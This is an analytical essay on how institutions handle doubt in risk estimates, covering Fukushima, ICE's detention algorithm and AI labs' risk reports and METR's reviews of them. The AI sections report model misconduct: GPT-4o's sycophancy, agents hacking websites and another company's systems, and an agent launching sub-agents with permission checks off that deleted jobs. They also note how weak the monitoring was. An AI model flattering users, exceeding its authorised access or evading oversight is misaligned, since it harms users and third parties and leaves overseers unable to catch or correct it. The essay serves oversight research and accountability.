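TEPCO did not tell the nuclear regulator about its 15.7-metre tsunami estimate until 7 March 2011. Four days later, a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant and cut power to its cooling systems, and three reactors melted down.

Japanese courts have since disagreed about how much weight the estimate deserved.

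| Date | Court | Question | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Supreme Court | Must the state compensate residents? | No |
| July 2022 | Tokyo District Court | Must former executives pay TEPCO damages? | Yes, about 13.3 trillion yen |
| January 2023 | Tokyo High Court | Were three former executives criminally negligent? | No, acquittals upheld |
| March 2025 | Supreme Court | The same criminal case | Acquittals of the two surviving defendants final |
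| June 2025 | Tokyo High Court | The same damages case | Award overturned |

The district court in 2022 was the most critical of TEPCO. The Asahi Shimbun's *‘Angry’ court ruling blasts former TEPCO execs’ inaction* (2022) reports that the court found the 2002 assessment had "considerable scientific reliability" because leading earthquake researchers had compiled it, and took a similar view of the 2008 calculation. The court also held that a nuclear accident could do so much damage that operators had to guard against even a remote possibility of one.

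The Supreme Court had accepted a month earlier that the tsunami calculation was reasonable, according to the Japan Atomic Industrial Forum, an industry body. But it still ruled for the state, reasoning that a seawall designed for the predicted tsunami would probably not have prevented the accident. The real earthquake was much larger than the one in the calculation, and the wave came from a different direction.

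On 6 March 2025 the Supreme Court ended the only criminal trial over the disaster. Prosecutors had charged Muto and another former vice-president, Ichiro Takekuro, over the deaths of more than 40 hospital patients who had to evacuate after the accident, according to AFP's *Acquittal of Fukushima operator ex-bosses finalised* (2025). The former chairman, Tsunehisa Katsumata, had faced the same charge but died in 2024.

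Three months later, the Tokyo High Court overturned the damages award. It ruled that the executives could not have foreseen the tsunami and was not persuaded that the 2002 assessment gave them enough reason to act, according to JURIST's *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling*. TerraDaily reported that the shareholders who had brought the case on the company's behalf planned to appeal.

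The rulings of 2025 therefore support the executives' defence, and it would be wrong to say that they were found in court to have ignored a reliable warning. But a court deciding on guilt or damages asks whether the evidence was strong enough to make particular people liable. An engineer can ask the less demanding question of whether a 15.7-metre estimate justified cheaper precautions while the experts studied it. The district court thought TEPCO might have averted the disaster by making important buildings watertight, which would not have required closing the plant or waiting for a seawall.

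The estimate was close to the height of the real tsunami, which reached up to about 15 metres, but this was partly luck because the calculation assumed a smaller earthquake. Criticism of TEPCO's decision has to be based on what its managers knew in 2008.

### Forecasts of the radioactive plume

Japan also had a computer system, SPEEDI, for forecasting how the wind would spread radioactive material after an accident. It was supposed to use measurements of how much material the plant was releasing. The earthquake and the loss of power at Fukushima cut off those measurements, so the system could not predict radiation doses.

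During the 2011 Fukushima accident, the operators of SPEEDI, Japan's system for predicting the spread of radioactivity, did not know how much was being released, so they ran it assuming one unit per hour. A map made this way shows where a release at a given hour would drift and which places would get more of it than others, but not whether the amount is dangerous. Staff sent some of these maps to the prime minister's office, but the maps did not reach the prime minister, Naoto Kan, and the government drew its evacuation zones as circles around the plant.

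The government published its first SPEEDI map on 23 March, 12 days after the earthquake. By then, thousands of people from the town of Namie had fled north-west to the district of Tsushima and stayed there for several days. Heavy fallout landed in the same area on 15 March.

Officials said the results were only hypothetical because the size of the release was unknown. In May 2011 Goshi Hosono, an adviser to the prime minister, admitted that officials had also been afraid of causing panic. The two reasons are hard to separate, because people are probably more likely to overreact to a map that doesn't show how much danger they are in.

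Two official inquiries disagreed about how useful the maps were. A government-appointed committee concluded that even knowing the wind direction would have helped towns choose when to leave and which way to go. An independent commission set up by parliament did not think SPEEDI was accurate enough to define the first evacuation zones. Both could be right. The maps were a poor basis for fixed boundaries because nobody knew when the next large release would come and the wind kept changing, but the mayor of Namie could still have learned from them that Tsushima might not be safe.

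### The detention program that stopped recommending release

Since 2013, the immigration agency ICE has had a program, the Risk Classification Assessment, that helps officers decide whether to detain people they have arrested or release them until their immigration hearings. The Bronx Defenders' *Settlement Secures Right to Consideration of Release for People Arrested by ICE* explains that federal law requires an individual decision for each person and that the program considers factors such as family ties.

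The Bronx Defenders, who provide free lawyers, and the New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU) sued ICE's New York office in 2020. They allege in NYCLU's *ICE Defied Court Orders, Maintained Secret No-Release Policy* that ICE altered its risk assessment program in mid-2017 so that the program could no longer recommend release. They also allege that ICE made the program classify long-term US residents as high risks.

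The figures in their complaint came from ICE, but only after the NYCLU went to court to get them, according to the NYCLU's *Jose L. Velesaca v. Decker et al*. From 2013 to June 2017, ICE's New York office released about 47% of people the government had classified as low risk. From June 2017 to September 2019, it released 3%, as Documented's *Settlement Forces ICE to Justify Detaining Immigrants with Disabilities* (2022) reports.

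A change in the kind of people ICE arrested is unlikely to explain such a fall, because both figures cover only people the government itself considered low risk. If the allegation about long-term residents is true, it should also have become harder to be classed as low risk, which makes the 3% even more striking. But the figures can't separate the effect of the program from that of orders to the officers who made the final decisions. In January 2017 President Trump had signed an order to end the practice of releasing migrants soon after their arrest, so officers may have become stricter regardless of what the program showed them.

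The alteration would still have removed something useful. When a program can recommend either detention or release, an officer who wants to detain someone may have to explain why the program recommended release. If the program can never recommend release, its output can never conflict with a decision to detain, and a supervisor can learn nothing about the person in custody from the lack of a release recommendation.

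ICE disputed the allegations and denied ever having a "No-Release Policy". In March 2020, about a month after the lawsuit began, a federal judge ordered the New York office to make individual assessments. NYCLU (2020) described the ruling as restoring fair decisions on release within 48 hours of arrest. The plaintiffs later returned to court, claiming an ICE official had revealed that the agency was still using the altered program.

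A settlement in March 2022 gave everyone arrested by the New York office the right to a fair assessment for release. It ended the case without a trial, so it did not establish who had ordered the change to the program or why.

In March 2025 the plaintiffs accused ICE of breaking the agreement. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported* (2025), they said in their motion that the office released one person and offered bond to nobody between January 2024 and February 2025, a detention rate of 99.8%. One release at that rate implies about 500 people. The Bronx Defenders' *Federal Judge Orders ICE to Follow the Law* reports that a judge later ordered ICE to comply and put it under continued monitoring.

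### Habit, cost, fear and policy

Columbia is the clearest example of uncertainty absorption, because the doubt shrank each time someone passed the conclusion on. The engineers knew that Crater was being used far outside its tested range. They put this in the last lines of their slide, McCormack turned it into a general remark about uncertainty, and Ham left it out. The doubt was lost mostly through habit, since managers had come to expect good news about foam after years of safe landings. Ham deliberately stopped the request for photographs, but does not seem to have known what they might reveal.

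The Reactor Safety Study fits this pattern only partly. A good deal of its uncertainty was lost in honest calculations, and a short summary of a study that large was bound to leave things out. But the staff kept misleading labels on the charts after reading an objection to them. Lewis's group did not accuse the staff of deceit. The staff seem to have come to care more about defending the study than about checking whether its opponents had a point.

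Uncertainty absorption can't explain what TEPCO's executives did, because the alarming estimate reached them. They questioned it and postponed acting on it. Prosecutors alleged that they wanted to avoid the expense of a seawall. This motive is plausible but remains an allegation, and the executives may have sincerely doubted the estimate. TEPCO withheld the estimate from the regulator for three years, so the regulator could not judge its reliability for itself.

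NASA and TEPCO both used doubt about a model as a reason to set aside its alarming result. In its summary, the NRC played down doubt about a reassuring result. Each organisation demanded more certainty from a prediction that would have caused it trouble than from one that suited it. An outsider can check for this without knowing anyone's motives, by asking whether the same weakness in a model would have mattered as much if its result had been welcome.

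The officials who held back the SPEEDI maps had a better excuse than most, because the maps were incomplete and a badly timed evacuation can also kill people. But fear of panic was a reason to explain the maps carefully, not to withhold them from local officials who had to choose where to send people.

The change to ICE's program is the hardest to explain as an accident. Somebody had to decide which recommendations it could make, and the alleged change matched the new government's policy. But policy may not fully explain what came later. Most of the period with a 99.8% detention rate fell under President Biden, whose government had signed the settlement. By then, detaining nearly everyone may have become routine at the New York office.

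## How AI laboratories handle dissent in their own risk assessments

Before an AI developer releases a model, it has to judge how dangerous the model is, and most of the evidence comes from its own staff. Some developers publish their judgement and the reasons for it in a *risk report*. The staff can disagree about the danger as much as reactor experts or shuttle engineers do, and the company that summarises their opinions also sells the model.

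### Tests that no longer rule anything out

Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The company's safety policy had set a threshold, AI R&D-4, for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. Anthropic was concerned that such a model could speed up AI progress until existing ways of assessing and reducing risk stopped working. If a model crossed the threshold, the company had to explain in writing how it had dealt with the risk that the model would pursue harmful goals.

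Anthropic had previously used tests to show that its models were below the threshold. A low score can settle the matter, because a model that fails simple research tasks cannot do a researcher's job. A high score can't, because the job involves much that the tests leave out. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6, a long account of the model's abilities and safety tests, gives these results among others:

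| Task | Threshold | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Make a low-level program run faster | 100 times faster | 190 times (427 with experimental tools) |
| Make the training of a small language model faster | 4 times faster | 34 times |
| Carry out a set of small research projects | Score of 0.6 | 0.6124 |
| Write a compiler for an unfamiliar language | 90% of complex tests passed | 65.8% |

By Anthropic's estimate, a human expert would need about 40 hours to make the program in the first task 300 times faster.

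A test is *saturated* when models score too high for it to be informative. Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 had saturated most of its automated tests of research ability and expected to stop using them. It based its decision mainly on a staff survey, and suggested that later assessments might also have to rely more on expert judgement. People can consider things a test misses, but they can also misread a question or guess which answer their employer would prefer.

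### Sixteen employees

Anthropic asked 16 technical employees whether Opus 4.6 could become a "drop-in replacement" for an entry-level researcher within three months. It told them to assume better tools and better *scaffolding*, the software around a model that lets it run programs and keep notes. Earlier surveys had concentrated on heavy users of Claude, whose work may be unusually easy to automate, so this time Anthropic deliberately included other staff. It acknowledged the drawback that people who rarely use a model know less about what it can do.

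Eleven of the 16 respondents thought a replacement was unlikely within three months, three thought it was likely, and two thought it was already possible. Several of these last five seemed to contradict themselves in other answers, for example by doubting that the model could handle a week-long task even with human help. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that each either had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection.

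The system card includes the original answers and the follow-up, but its summary of the results, shortly before that passage, says that "0 of 16 participants" believed the model could be made into a replacement. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published later the same month, repeats the claim: "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined." It refers readers to the system card but does not mention that five people had first answered differently. One more sentence could have reported their original answers, much as some government agencies attach a dissenting opinion to a decision.

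Anthropic also expressed less doubt about its conclusion in the later document. In the system card, it called the case for ruling out the threshold "more tenuous than for any previous model" and placed Opus 4.6 in a "gray zone". In the executive summary of the risk report, it described the model as "far from" able to automate research in important fields and rated the risk "very low". These statements are compatible, because automating a whole field is much harder than replacing one junior researcher. Anthropic also acknowledged in the body of the risk report that ruling out the lower threshold had become less straightforward, but the summary gives no indication that it found the decision difficult.

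### METR's objections

METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, reviewed the section on automated R&D in Anthropic's risk report between March and May 2026. It published two versions of its review, one on the report as it stood and one on the report as METR expected Anthropic to revise it. The revised version, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), says in an appendix that one of the five people contacted had never directly answered the question.

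| Answer | At first | After follow-up, as METR counts it |
|---|---|---|
| Unlikely within three months | 11 | 15 |
| Likely with improvements | 3 | 0 |
| Already possible | 2 | 0 |
| No direct answer | 0 | 1 |

Anthropic had told METR that one respondent "was clearly answering something different". That may well be true, but it doesn't make the person's answer a "no". In its original review, METR classed the mistake as a significant issue because Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one.

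The available answers were a bigger problem. The lowest-risk option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so all 16 people would have chosen it whether they put the chance at 45% or 1%. In either case, Anthropic could have reported that nobody thought the model met the threshold. A 45% chance of a dangerous ability would be alarming, so even a unanimous result could not support a rating of "very low". METR recommended adding an option such as "less than 1%", or letting people write in any percentage.

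METR also thought that the follow-up could have biased the result, since people may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in conversation than on a form. Even without that pressure, contacting only the five people who gave high-risk answers can lower the number of such answers but never raise it. Suppose that three of the five high-risk answers were misunderstandings, and so were two of the 11 low-risk ones. Contacting all 16 people would leave four high-risk answers, the two genuine ones and two corrected from low-risk. Contacting only the five would leave two.

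The questionnaire may also have encouraged low-risk answers. Its opening line described it as one of the main inputs for "ruling out or in" ASL-4, Anthropic's next, stricter level of safeguards. The table with the crucial question was headed with a request for capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR considered the wording, the follow-up and the small sample of 16 people minor issues. If 16 randomly chosen employees all answered "unlikely", up to about 17% of the whole staff could still disagree, at 95% confidence.

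METR was more concerned about whether employees can judge these things at all. In its 2025 trial, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20% faster, when the tools had actually slowed them down by 19%. Those tools are now out of date, but people's ability to judge their own productivity may not have improved as fast as the tools. In the Opus 4.6 survey, staff estimated that the model had raised their productivity by anywhere from 30% to 700%. Some of that range must reflect different kinds of work, but it doesn't suggest that staff had a reliable, shared way to measure productivity.

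Even a perfect survey would have answered only part of the question. METR pointed out that AI could greatly speed up research before it fully replaced researchers, for instance by running all the experiments while people chose the direction. METR was therefore "uncertain" whether ruling out full automation was enough to call the risk low. Anthropic had also treated AI research as an early warning for other fields. METR thought this was probably right but wanted an argument for it.

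### Why METR accepted the conclusion

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low, but it did not think the risk report had shown this. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had only had the report's evidence. By the time of the review, however, it also had its own test results, and Opus 4.6 had been in public use for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field.

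Anthropic had also examined its staff's use of Claude and found many real research tasks that the model had failed and that an entry-level researcher would have found straightforward. These failures seem more persuasive than the 16 opinions in Anthropic's survey as evidence about whether the model could replace a researcher. Anthropic gave METR examples of the model's mistakes. These and other internal data meaningfully lowered METR's estimate of the risk, though not enough for METR to call the risk very low without outside evidence.

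Anthropic published the five answers in the system card before METR's review began, and it told METR about the person who had not answered. The evidence therefore doesn't suggest that Anthropic tried to hide the answers. METR had no reason to think that the follow-up put strong pressure on anyone, though it saw only Anthropic's summaries of the conversations. The favourable result also saved the company little work. Because it was unsure about the threshold, Anthropic prepared the kind of sabotage report that its policy would have required if the model had crossed it.

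But Anthropic still left the five answers out of the sentence that most readers would rely on. Only people who looked up the system card could see that almost a third of the group had initially given a higher-risk answer. The conclusion seems to have been correct, but that can't justify how Anthropic counted the answers, because most of the evidence that convinced METR came later.

### Who could stop the review

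METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and Anthropic checked both versions of the review before publication, mainly to remove sensitive information. METR could reveal whether Anthropic had removed anything, and Anthropic removed nothing.

Anthropic also had a general power to veto publication. METR disclosed this, explained that the two organisations were still testing the process, and said it wanted future agreements to cover only redactions. A veto could suppress an entire dissenting assessment, and the possibility of one might make a reviewer more cautious. But Anthropic would have found it hard to use the veto quietly, because it had allowed METR to say publicly throughout that it was reviewing the report, and people would have noticed if no review appeared.

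The final text is fairly blunt for something its subject could have blocked. That is some evidence that the veto did little harm here, but it can't show what would have happened if METR had concluded that the risk was high.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses the risk of AI agents acting without permission inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's announcement, reproduced in backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, each company could approve which of its non-public evidence METR disclosed but "had no editorial control". METR also stated that no company had redacted anything important to the report's conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. Readers can give more weight to a favourable finding when the company had no power to block criticism.

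### Corrections and later assessments

METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March 2026 and both versions of its review on 27 April. It expected Anthropic to clarify that one person had never directly answered, and to add that the survey had asked about "modest" improvements to scaffolding, because the risk report had left out the word "modest". METR still advised people to read the original review, which covers the report as first published, and promised another review if the actual changes affected its opinion. METR's expectation is good evidence that Anthropic had accepted the point, but it does not show that the correction was made.

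METR's *Sabotage Risk Report Opus 4.6 Review* (March 2026) had two versions, one assessing Anthropic's February report and the other a revised report that METR expected to become public. This approach gives a company a reason to fix mistakes, because a better report gets a better review. It can also make the original mistakes easy to miss, which METR avoided by listing in an appendix the two issues it had dropped.

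The system card's figure of "0 of 16" also needed correcting. The card's change log, which runs to 6 March, records the correction of a test score from 53.1% to 53.0% but nothing about the survey, though METR had not yet sent its objections by then.

Anthropic kept using staff surveys but added other evidence. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model announced in April, includes survey results, three extracts that illustrate how the model fell short of the company's researchers, and an analysis of how quickly Anthropic's models were improving. Anthropic had also changed the threshold, and now asked whether AI was compressing two years of progress into one, which partly addresses METR's point about acceleration. It concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed this threshold, but held the conclusion "with less confidence than for any prior model".

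METR had also asked for larger samples. Its own survey, run between February and April 2026, reached 349 technical researchers, engineers and managers, according to posts reproduced by backlist. They answered questions about how they used AI tools at work, so the results can't replace the missing answers about Opus 4.6, but a company with hundreds of technical staff could evidently question more than 16 of them.

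### OpenAI's testers and GPT-4o

A vague doubt is harder to deal with than a ticked box. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version turned out to be sycophantic, flattering people and agreeing with them too readily. OpenAI described how this happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025).

The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and users in small trials seemed to like it, but some expert testers had reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no pre-release test that specifically measured sycophancy, so it had no score to support the testers' concern. It relied on the favourable results and released the update on 25 April. The company began withdrawing the update three days later and acknowledged that releasing it had been the wrong decision.

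User approval was a particularly poor check in this case because people tend to like flattery, so the fault could appear as an improvement in the trials. The testers used a different method, so their doubts deserved more weight than their number alone would suggest.

The testers had not identified sycophancy as the problem, and OpenAI's decision looks easier with hindsight. Testers may often feel uneasy about updates that turn out to be harmless. Without a record of those cases, nobody can calculate how often their unease is justified, and a company that delayed every update on one person's hunch would release very little. But a delay of a few days to find out what was bothering the testers would have done little harm. NASA's managers faced a similar choice when they decided whether to request photographs of Columbia's wing.

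OpenAI said it would be willing to block future releases over qualitative concerns, even when the measurements looked good. It also promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as possible reasons not to launch. This would give testers' impressions some formal weight, though managers would still have to decide which were serious.

### Three estimates and a shelved model

In June 2026, METR published three conflicting estimates of the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol: 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR did not consider any of the estimates robust.

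The estimates of 11.3, 71 and 270 hours range from about a day and a half of work to almost seven 40-hour weeks. A manager might give a model with the lowest figure a short, closely supervised job, while a model with the highest might be able to run a substantial project. The mean is about 117 hours, which is not close to any of the estimates.

Publishing all three estimates prevents METR from choosing the most convenient one, but other people still can. A company could quote the highest to advertise its model or the lowest to calm a regulator. The warning that none is robust helps only if people quote it with the numbers. Readers also need to know why the estimates differ. METR's *June 2026 Progress Report* (2026) lists both the evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol and research notes on how modelling assumptions affect time horizons.

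In September 2026, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had abandoned a planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*).

In that case the bad test result stopped the release, unlike the testers' doubts about GPT-4o. The result came from a test of a specific failure, which is easier to defend in a meeting than a feeling. OpenAI was also under much more pressure to be careful, because its agents had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July. The decision is evidence that an internal safety test can stop a release at OpenAI, but it is weak evidence of how the company treats less definite warnings. Outsiders are also more likely to hear about a cancelled launch than about doubts that managers overruled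 without visible harm.

### Anthropic's August risk report

Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August 2026, covering events up to 15 July. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company raised its rating for catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". A *misaligned* model is roughly one that acts in ways its developers or a reasonable person would object to. The February report covered this risk under the heading of sabotage and rated it "very low but not negligible".

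According to a news article carried by Webull, Anthropic said that its existing arguments would probably still support "very low", but it chose the higher rating because it had become less certain, partly after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. It was also less confident in its assessment of automated research than in previous reports. Unlike NASA and TEPCO, Anthropic treated uncertainty as a reason for more caution. It is unclear how much the change means, because words such as "low" have no fixed probability that anyone could check against events.

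Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes the argument as starting from the claim that current models probably lack strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to plan or do harm without leaving signs in their written reasoning or actions. Later claims depend on this one. If models lack these capabilities, serious misalignment would probably have shown up in testing, and staff would probably catch a harmful plan before it succeeded.

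In its risk assessment, Anthropic admitted that it might be wrong about covert capabilities and that many of its other claims would then fail. It was also less confident in ruling out misalignment that appears only in special circumstances than misalignment that appears everywhere. Mowshowitz welcomes this openness but complains that Anthropic sometimes concedes an objection without changing its conclusion. He also doubts that listing eight ways a model could cause a catastrophe and answering each one reveals much about dangers missing from the list.

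The report includes a review by Claude. According to Mowshowitz, Claude raised a concern he shares, that training may have affected the measures Anthropic uses to check whether its models are aligned. Publishing the review lets readers see this criticism, but Claude is hardly an independent reviewer of its own safety, since a flaw in the model could also affect its review.

Several incidents in the report are relevant to the claim that staff would notice a problem. In one set of tests, Claude models had unintended internet access on 141,006 occasions and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic discovered this only when events at OpenAI led it to search its old records. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, adds that the incidents happened in an area where the company's monitoring sampled 0.2% of activity. If each incident was a single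 record, the chance of sampling at least one of the three was about 0.6%.

In another case, an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents with permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. The normal monitoring covered neither the employee's use of AI nor the extra agents. Staff found out because the jobs had disappeared.

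The Next Web considers a gap in Anthropic's protection against biological weapons more serious than the misalignment rating that led most of the news coverage. Anthropic uses filters called classifiers to block dangerous requests, but they were off for 133 million chats with contractors from May 2025 to April 2026. The February report listed these filters among its safeguards and rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible" while the gap was still open. If nobody working on the report knew about the gap, asking them for their honest opinions would not have uncovered it.

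Outside reviewers might have a better chance. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is independent of the company's shareholders and helps choose its directors. In April 2026, Anthropic amended its safety policy so that the trust may request an outside review of a risk report and must approve the company's choice of reviewers. By July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had separate sections on redactions and on reviewers' selection and access. But the trust had not requested a review of the August report, and Mowshowitz thinks it should at least do so next time.

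Another check is to let employees read the redacted text. Anthropic reported in its *2025 Pilot Risk Report* (2025) that it had shown all of this text to METR, to the internal team that challenges its safety claims and to technical staff more broadly. It also asked METR and the internal team whether the redactions were appropriate. Employees who can compare the two versions may notice if a redaction protects the company's reputation rather than a secret. This check would not have exposed the mistake in the Opus 4.6 survey, because Anthropic had summarised the missing answer as a "no" rather than redacting it. METR learned otherwise only from its correspondence with the company.

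## What people do when they are shown doubt

Officials who held back the SPEEDI maps after the Fukushima accident were partly afraid of causing panic. A more common worry is that people who see doubt will stop trusting the institution or will be too confused to use the information. Researchers have studied loss of trust mainly among members of the public reading statistics, and confusion mainly among professionals who use a model's scores at work.

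### Ranges and vague warnings

The main evidence on trust comes from van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*. They ran four online experiments with 4,249 people in total, and a fifth on the BBC News website. In one online experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or global warming. The plain version of the unemployment text gave an estimate of 1,484,000 people out of work. A second version added a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third added a warning that the number could be somewhat higher or lower.

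On a seven-point scale, average trust in the number was 4.52 for the plain version, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the vague warning. The range caused no significant drop, but the warning lowered trust by about one point.

The table pools the four online experiments. Each figure is the difference from the plain version, divided by the standard deviation of people's answers.

| | Numerical range | Vague warning |
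|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seemed | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the people who produced it | −0.03 | −0.21 |

If the answers follow a bell curve, an effect of −0.55 means that about 71% of people who read the vague warning trusted the number less than the average reader of the plain version did. Among people who read the range, the share is about 56%. With no effect, it would be 50%.

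Single hedging words such as "estimated" or "around" neither lowered trust nor made the number seem less certain. In the experiment on migration figures, people's views on immigration affected how much they trusted the number but not how they reacted to the doubt about it.

On the BBC website, 1,531 readers rated a real article on unemployment. Some saw a rate of 3.9%, and others saw an estimated 3.9% with a range of 3.7% to 4.1%. The range made the figure seem slightly less certain, but trust in the figure and in the statisticians did not change significantly. These readers had volunteered and already thought highly of the statisticians, so they may not represent people who distrust official figures.

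Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, repeated the test with 10,519 people in 12 countries during the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic. Participants read that about 17% of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care. Some also saw a range of 10% to 34%, and others saw a vague warning that the number was uncertain. The range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale, and the warning lowered it by 0.26. Only the warning significantly lowered trust in the people who produced the number, by 0.12 points.

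A second experiment, with 2,309 people in Britain, compared current deaths with a forecast for the following week. Showing a range did not significantly affect trust in either number. No way of showing doubt increased trust, so the results give little support to the hope that admitting uncertainty makes an institution seem more honest. Kerr and his co-authors also cite an earlier COVID-19 study in which people who saw a range for future deaths expressed less trust in scientists generally.

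Trust may have held up partly because readers did not take in how much doubt there was. In the British experiment, the forecast was 591 deaths a day with a range of 371 to 1,081, yet people who saw the range found the number no less certain than people who did not. Van der Bles and colleagues found that halving or doubling the width of a range made no clear difference to how uncertain the number seemed. An institution can therefore show a range without harming its reputation, but readers may not learn from the range alone how uncertain the number is.

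A reader who learns that the true figure could be twice the estimate should also trust the estimate less. An institution's fear of showing doubt would be justified if readers lost trust in the institution itself, but showing them ranges caused almost no such loss.

All these experiments showed people doubt about one number from one source. None showed them two experts or models openly contradicting each other, which may be harder to accept. A range would also hide the pattern of disagreement in Baker's case, where two models gave about 90% and one gave 15%. Someone who saw only "64%, range 15% to 90%", and didn't know how many models were used, couldn't tell whether one model was an outlier or the predictions were widely spread. The findings support showing a range, but they don't establish how the public would react to a published minority report.

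### Trusting a machine too little or too much

*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) surveys earlier research on two opposite mistakes that professionals can make when they use a model's scores. *Algorithm aversion*, which Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey studied in a 2015 paper, is the tendency to discount an algorithm's forecasts after seeing it make mistakes, even when it does better than the human alternative. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output and miss errors that the person had enough information to catch.

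Showing people a model's confidence could in principle reduce both mistakes, by helping them see when to follow the model and when to think again. Suppose a model handles 100 cases. It is 95% confident in 60 of them and right in 57, and it is 60% confident in the other 40 and right in 24. A clerk who always follows the model gets 81 right. If she is right 75% of the time on her own in both groups, she gets 75 right by ignoring it. If she follows it only in the 60 high-confidence cases and decides the rest herself, she gets 57 + 30 = 87 right.

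That gain depends on her doing well on the cases that are difficult for the model. If she gets only 55% of them right, her total falls to 57 + 22 = 79, which is worse than following the model every time. Showing low confidence helps most when the person has information that the model lacks.

In practice, the gain often does not appear. The meta-analysis *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* reports that in recent experiments, people and AI working together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. It gives relying on the AI too much or too little as possible reasons. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, a paper on comparing photographs of faces, describes earlier studies in which people with AI help never did better than the AI alone.

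### Two scores for one applicant

Lee and colleagues tested how much a model's score affects expert decisions at a highly selective American university. Many applicants had stopped submitting standardised test scores, and the university had introduced a model to help admissions officers decide which files to review early.

The researchers built two models to predict whether the university would admit an applicant. Both used the same method and the same kinds of information, but one was trained on one year of admission decisions and the other on two. On past applications, one model ranked a randomly chosen admitted applicant above a randomly chosen rejected one 86.9% of the time, and the other 87.8% of the time. Guessing would score 50% on this measure of accuracy, which is called AUROC.

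Officers saw a score from 1 to 10, where 10 meant that the model rated the applicant among the tenth most likely to get in. The two models gave different scores to 73.2% of the 19,545 applicants in the 2022 admissions round, a clear case of predictive multiplicity. The researchers chose at random which model's score to show for each application, because it would have been unethical to give some applicants a score they knew to be worse.

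Among the 14,305 applicants with conflicting scores, the university admitted about 4.0% of those whose lower score was shown and about 4.4% of those whose higher score was shown. The estimated effect of showing the higher score was 0.42 percentage points (standard error 0.33). The 95% interval runs from about −0.2 to +1.1 points, so the true effect may well be zero.

A rise of 1.1 points, the top of that interval, would increase an applicant's chance of a place from 4.0% to 5.1%, or by more than a quarter. The experiment rules out a large effect on the university's decisions as a whole, but it can't rule out one that would matter to an applicant.

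Applicants in the middle of the scale rarely get in, whatever their exact score, which could have hidden an effect. Lee and colleagues therefore looked separately at 3,561 applicants with conflicting scores, at least one of which was a 9 or 10. The average effect for them was about −0.5 points, so there was no sign that the higher score helped.

If officers had relied on the score, a wider gap between the two scores should also have had a larger effect. Of 12 comparisons by the size and direction of the gap, three were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce about 0.6 on average. But in two of the three, the higher score went with *fewer* admissions, and there is no obvious reason why officers would behave that way.

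The most important uncertainty is whether the officers used the scores at all. Admission rates rose with the score, but they would have done so even if no officer had looked at a score, because the models had learned to predict admissions. Lee and colleagues are therefore wrong to infer from this rise that the scores were "consequential inputs." They accept that officers may have given the scores little weight. Officers may also have used the scores sensibly and discounted small differences, and the experiment cannot distinguish the two explanations.

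The officers never saw that the models disagreed, either. The university showed them one score and hid the other, and in this office the hidden disagreement seems to have done little harm. The experiment did not test how officers would react to seeing two conflicting scores side by side.

The result may not carry over to other offices. These admissions officers were experienced and had essays, recommendation letters and information about each applicant's background. The university described the score as a rough guide and never used it as a cut-off. An immigration officer looking at a face match on a phone has much less evidence to check it against, and a clerk who must detain everyone scoring above 50% has no discretion.

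Experience may also matter. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), a study of a child-abuse hotline, reports that newer workers' decisions followed the risk scores more closely than those of senior workers who had made such decisions before the tool arrived. This doesn't prove that newer workers deferred to the score, since the two groups may have differed in other ways. Still, results from experienced admissions officers may not apply to beginners.

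Expert discretion does not always correct a model's errors. Lee and colleagues describe hotline workers who were less likely to follow a score when it misestimated the risk, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. But they also describe judges in Kentucky who replaced recommended bail terms with harsher ones more often for Black defendants than for comparable white defendants.

### Child-welfare workers and the middle of the scale

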